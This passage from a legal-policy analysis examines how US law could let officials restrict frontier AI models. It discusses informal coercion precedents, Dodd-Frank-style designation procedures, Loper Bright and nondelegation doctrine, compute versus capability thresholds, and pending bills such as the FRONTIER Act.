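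Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and access to the courts. But he worries that an unpublished system lets officials favor friends and punish critics without anyone being able to prove it. The Foundation for American Innovation, from a different part of the political spectrum, complains that even the administration doesn't seem to know what a company must do to get approval.

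The counterargument is that the companies agreed. In September, six of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Anthropic and OpenAI let the government test their models years before the June order. The Congressional Research Service treats the program as voluntary and worries about gaps if major developers decline to join.

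Large developers also have selfish reasons to cooperate. Just Security argues that government approval lets them present themselves as responsible and helps keep smaller rivals out. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would even push for mandatory evaluations.

Both sides are partly right, because a company can welcome government testing and still resent a particular delay. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, but considered cooperation the best way to get wider access, which sounds like reluctant consent. Whether it was also unlawful coercion depends on what officials threatened, and Conner infers the threat mainly from what had just happened to Anthropic.

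### Can anyone challenge informal pressure?

An official doesn't need a statute to make a request, so a challenger has to show that the request was really a threat. The best precedents involve free speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship even though the commission could not punish anyone. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously allowed a suit against a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the gun group because of its views. The Court considered the regulator's words, her power over the insurers and how they reacted.

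*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how such cases fail. Two states and several social media users sued after officials urged the companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court found no standing because the companies had their own reasons for removing posts and the plaintiffs could not connect particular removals to particular officials. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have had one advantage over those plaintiffs, since OpenAI publicly attributed the limited launch to the government's request. But OpenAI might have limited the launch anyway, and the broad release in July would probably have ended the case.

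A developer's claim would also depend on what officials pressured it to do. If they demanded that a model give different answers on political questions, *Vullo* would be a strong precedent. If they asked the developer to delay a model that breaks into computers, the developer would first have to persuade a court that releasing it was protected speech, and then that the officials were trying to suppress that speech rather than prevent an attack.

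### Why a developer may prefer not to sue

A developer that thinks an export order is unlawful could disobey it and raise the objection as a defense. In a prosecution, a judge would interpret the statute without deferring to the department. But a developer is very unlikely to take this risk, because ECRA allows fines of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each willful violation, and a popular model might serve millions of foreign users in a day.

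Suing first avoids that danger but takes time. In June negotiation was faster, and Anthropic had both models back within three weeks. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, lists what Anthropic agreed to in return, including coordinating future launches with the government. A lawsuit might eventually have freed Anthropic from that commitment, but each month without its best model would have sent customers to competitors.

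Anthropic did sue over the supply chain designation, which threatened lasting harm to its business with the government and government contractors. Talks had broken down over two terms it refused to give up, and the APA or a special review statute allowed it to seek judicial review. A company has much less reason to sue over an export order that officials can lift in exchange for promises.

Settlements can also strengthen the government's position in a later case, because courts trust long-established powers more than new ones. If the department restricts several more models and each developer settles, the department's lawyers can describe the power as established even though no judge has approved it.

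## What a statute would have to say

Most of the legal trouble with the June export order came from words that Congress wrote before frontier models existed. A new statute could avoid this trouble by expressly giving a named agency the power to designate models. The statute would also need criteria, stated consequences, a limited power to update the criteria, and a fair procedure. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, under which the Financial Stability Oversight Council designates nonbank financial companies, already contains nearly all of these elements.

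### Dodd-Frank section 113 as a model

Section 113 doesn't cover an ordinary AI developer, because at least 85% of a company's business must be financial, but its drafting is worth copying. Under the text in LegalFix's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies*, the Council "may determine" that the Federal Reserve shall supervise a company. At least two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the chair, and they cannot delegate the decision. Each of these provisions removes an objection that a designated company would otherwise raise.

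| Element | In section 113 | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A named agency | The Council, which may not delegate the decision | Congress would not have given this power to an agency outside its field |
| An express power to designate | The Council "may determine" that a company needs supervision | The agency found the power in a vague word (*Loper Bright*) |
| Criteria | A possible threat to financial stability, judged by ten listed factors and other risk-related ones | Congress gave away its lawmaking power without guidance (nondelegation) |
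| Stated consequences | Federal Reserve supervision and stricter financial standards | Congress did not clearly authorize so large a power (major questions) |
| A limited power to update | The Council may add risk-related factors, but no agency can change the 85% test | The agency rewrote the statute (*Loper Bright*) |
| A procedure | Notice, a hearing, yearly review and a right to sue | The company had no chance to respond (due process) |

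The Council's rule, in eCFR's *Council determinations regarding nonbank financial companies*, repeats the statutory standard and voting requirement almost word for word, so a company can't argue that the rule goes further than the statute.

In an emergency, the Council can waive the usual hearing, but it must notify the company quickly and allow it a hearing later, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 12, Banks and Banking*. A company has 30 days to go to court. An AI statute with the same terms would have let the Commerce Department act on the evening of June 12 and given Anthropic a date to contest the evidence.

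A court can set aside a poorly reasoned designation even if the agency clearly had the power to make it. The Council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, and a federal judge in Washington set the designation aside in March 2016. She accepted that the Council had the power to designate MetLife. But the Council had said in its 2012 guidance that it would consider how likely a company was to get into financial distress, and it then assumed that MetLife was in distress without acknowledging the change. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2018. An AI agency could lose in the same way if it promised to test a model's safeguards and then assumed that they would fail. Congress could at least prevent the dispute over cost by stating in the statute whether the agency must consider it.

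### Can Congress still leave the definition to an agency?

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), an Aspen Digital handbook for people who draft and interpret AI laws, warns that policymakers must get definitions right in the statute. It assumes that *Loper Bright* stopped them from giving agencies that job.

After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term, as it did in the overtime law at issue in *Mayfield*. Van Arsdale and Frazier give an example from pesticide law, which defines "pest" to include any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one. Congress could similarly define "frontier model" to include any general-purpose model that the Secretary of Commerce declares to be one, and then limit what the Secretary may declare.

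The handbook is right that drafters can no longer leave "frontier model" undefined and count on the agency to fill the gap, so Congress has to write the delegation into the statute.

Congress also has to choose the scope of that delegation. LawAI points out that if an agency can update only the training compute threshold, it may be unable to adapt when some other factor starts to matter more. A very broad delegation avoids this problem but leaves officials to decide, with little guidance, which products to regulate.

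Congress can also borrow a definition from outside experts. A regulation may adopt only a specified version of a technical standard, according to Van Arsdale and Frazier, but a statute can adopt future versions too. Federal law defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, which is privately published. A statute could similarly refer to a standards body's tests for dangerous capabilities, although a developer might object that a private group was making the law.

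### The nondelegation doctrine after Consumers' Research

The two statutory doctrines concern what Congress has authorized, whereas the nondelegation doctrine concerns whether the Constitution lets Congress authorize it. Under the usual test, a statute must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. LawAI notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine in only two cases, both in 1935, and has accepted instructions as loose as a requirement that rules be "generally fair and equitable". But some commentators expected the Court to replace this test with one like that in Justice Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), under which Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details.

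The Court declined to do so in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Federal law requires telephone companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and health clinics. The Federal Communications Commission sets the rate each quarter. The challengers argued that the payments were a tax and that Congress had to cap the rate or the total. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, answered that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, and that it had done both. The statute told the Commission to collect an amount "sufficient" for the programs, which the Court read as setting both a maximum and a minimum. The statute also described whom the programs serve and what kinds of service they may fund.

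Congress must still give an agency more guidance when it grants the agency more power. It needs to give almost none when the agency defines a minor technical term, but substantial guidance when the agency's decision affects the whole economy. A definition of "frontier model" could require either amount, depending on whether a model that meets it is banned or only requires a form.

Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority and added that broad delegations worry him less now that courts no longer defer under *Chevron* and apply the major questions doctrine. In his view, these two statutory doctrines already achieve much of what a stricter nondelegation doctrine would. Gorsuch dissented with Justices Thomas and Alito, so a drafter does not need their votes for a safe majority, but more precise criteria might win one or two of them.

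The case also matters for laws that use private auditors. A private company helps run the subsidy fund and calculates the figures behind the quarterly rate. The Court allowed this because the company is subordinate to the Commission, which makes the final decision. A statute could therefore require developers to hire auditors and let an agency act on the auditors' findings. The law would be much harder to defend if an auditor's refusal alone could keep a model off the market and the developer could not appeal to the agency.

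### Two draft clauses

The first clause is the kind of sentence that might appear in a bill after a frightening incident:

> The Secretary of Commerce may take appropriate action against AI systems posing unacceptable risk.

The second covers less and takes longer to write:

> The Secretary of Commerce may designate a frontier model if tests show that it could substantially help an untrained person to kill 100 or more people or to disable a power grid. No one may release a designated model until the Secretary approves its safeguards. The Secretary must show the developer the evidence and decide within 60 days of the developer's application. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary may change that number by rule, once a year, to any number from 10^24 to 10^28, to cover the most capable models.

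Suppose that in 2028 the Secretary uses the first clause to forbid the release of a model because it scored highly on a test of biological knowledge.

Under *Loper Bright*, the vague wording would hurt the Secretary's case less than it might appear to, because the Court treats flexible words such as "appropriate" as a grant of discretion. A judge would therefore review the choice of action leniently, but would still decide independently what counts as an "AI system" and whether "risk" covers only physical harm or also fraud and lost jobs.

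The major questions doctrine is the greater threat to a ban under the "appropriate action" clause. The clause shows that Congress wanted someone to act on AI, but "appropriate action" could mean a public warning, a recall or a licensing system for the whole industry. Gorsuch would probably find the phrase as vague as the word "system" in the Clean Power Plan case. Kavanaugh accepts that broad words can be clear enough, and Kagan and the justices who usually join her would read the clause in its ordinary sense. A ban might therefore survive by a vote or two, which is close enough to give a developer good reason to sue.

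The first clause would probably pass the nondelegation test, though a court might narrow it. In a 1980 case about workplace benzene, four justices read a requirement of "significant risk" into a safety statute, partly because the government's broader reading might have made the statute unconstitutional. A court could likewise limit "unacceptable risk" to grave and demonstrable dangers, but judges would then be writing the criteria that Congress had omitted.

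The second clause does better on all three tests. The Secretary has express power to designate models and change the number, and a court only has to enforce the range. Congress has stated the heaviest consequence in plain words, so the developer can't claim that the agency read it into the statute. The clause also states a policy and its boundaries, as *Consumers' Research* requires. Designating a model for spreading political rumors would fail, because the criteria do not mention them.

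Parties will still argue over whether particular test results meet the terms "substantially help" and "untrained person", although courts should mostly defer to the agency on those questions. Releasing a model might also count as protected speech. *Governing AI R&D* lists the safeguards that courts expect of a licensing system that restricts speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The clause provides clear standards and prompt decisions. Congress would have to add the burden of proof, and it should keep the clause out of the Export Control Reform Act, whose exemption from the APA would remove ordinary court review.

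### Precision and durability

Under the second clause, the Secretary could not designate a model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon if the developer used only 4 × 10^25 operations to train it. She would first have to lower the threshold by rule, and the developer may release the model in the meantime. The second clause's precise wording is easier to defend in court, but it would go out of date sooner than the first clause, which would cover this model immediately.

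The 10^26 threshold is already out of date in this way. Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less computing power than that. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold, since the disclosure covers only most of its 2026 models.

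The same threshold will also catch too many models. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration chose it in 2023. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then the category could include many unremarkable models and still miss some of the most capable ones.

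A range gives the agency some time. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, and less than the second clause's minimum of 10^24 after a little more than four. Congress would then have to amend the law, which may be reasonable for a power this large.

Van Arsdale and Frazier cite estimates that a federal rule takes six months to more than four years, with an average of three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. Congress can shorten the process by setting deadlines or by letting a rule take effect before the public comments on it. Courts have accepted very fast rulemaking for subjects that require it, such as weekly limits on the sale of some farm products.

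### Compute, capability or company

A compute threshold can be ambiguous about which computation counts. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) asks whether it should include computing power used for failed training runs or for generating synthetic training data. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 2 × 10^25 to generate data, the model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if data generation counts. Unless Congress lets the agency define how to count, a court will have to choose the best reading of "train" in the statute.

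A capability test measures something closer to the danger, so it should remain useful longer. But nobody can apply it until the model exists, so it can't determine who has duties that begin before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that it would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one would lead to regulation.

They prefer a test based on the company. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. The test would also cover dangers that do not come from one model, such as careless protection of a valuable training method. It would miss a small company that cheaply copied a large model's abilities. The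 sample definition of AI research, which mentions reasoning comparable to "typical human cognition", would also lead to litigation.

| Trigger | Can a developer apply it before training? | How it ages | Who could safely change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, once the law settles how to count | Quickly, in both directions | An agency, within a range set by Congress |
| Capability | No | Slowly, though the tests need replacing | An agency with express power to choose tests for listed dangers |
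| Company spending | Yes | Slowly | Congress, with automatic adjustment for inflation |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that AI companies set voluntary limits using another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, so it would be a poor legal trigger on its own.

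Congress could combine the triggers and attach different consequences to each. A company's spending could determine whether it must test its models and report the results, and a capability finding could determine which models face restrictions. Developers then could not escape designation by declining to test. Coverage also depends on whether the statute joins its triggers with "or" or "and". As LawAI explains, an early version of California's SB 1047 covered models that met a compute threshold *or* matched the performance of those that did, which included efficient models. The final version required high compute *and* a high training cost, which excluded them.

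### The bills before Congress

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. According to PolicyRisk, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and major updates. To count as "large", a developer and its affiliates must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months and earned revenue above $50 million. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

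According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report safety incidents, and the very largest must also hire licensed auditors. Because these duties follow from the thresholds, no official has to make a finding about a particular model, and there is no individual designation to challenge in court, as there was in *MetLife*.

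The FRONTIER Act does well under both Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with "narrow" power to make rules, including minimum requirements for the risk plans. If the Under Secretary used that power to forbid any release without government approval, a court would probably hold that the power to set the contents of a plan does not include the power to license models.

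The bill's definitions also settle a question that the June order raised. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines "deploy" to include making a model available to a third party "for use", so remote access counts even if the customer never receives a copy. The Under Secretary must write criteria for when a changed model counts as substantially modified, which would help to decide when a new version needs a new report.

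The bill lets the Under Secretary increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. This protects small companies and makes a nondelegation challenge very weak. However, an official who wanted to cover efficient models below 10^26 would have to ask Congress, since no court would read "increase" to mean "reduce". The bill would therefore help with Maldonado's problem of too many models, but not with the models that Kaplan's figures show it would miss.

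The deadlines are also ambitious, giving the Under Secretary 180 days for each of three major rules, about the shortest time that Van Arsdale and Frazier report for any rule. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The Constitution allows this only for officers whom a superior supervises, so the Secretary should have clear power to review the Under Secretary's decisions.

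Other proposals leave more to settle:

- A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. An express power to block would largely answer the major questions doctrine. The draft's safety in court would then depend on how it defines "unsafe", since an undefined term would bring back most of the problems of the first clause above.
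- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. The text on congress.wiki defines "deploy" to include providing access to a system and releasing an open-source one. The bill makes taking part in the program a condition of release, which is not the same as letting the department refuse a model that does badly. If Congress wants that power to exist, it should say so.
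- The U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would give a commission one year to set transparency requirements. This is an express delegation with a light consequence, so neither doctrine should cause much trouble.
- A House bill from June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, as described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Its main need is a workable definition of "dangerous".

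A House committee has also approved a bill to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Establishing the center would not by itself give it power over any model. Maldonado wants Congress to have the center develop a capability-based definition and update it regularly. That would be lawful if the statute expressly gave the definition legal effect and listed the dangers it must address.

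In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Her views will carry more weight when Democrats take control of the Senate in January. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the House bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two committees. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the session ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced.
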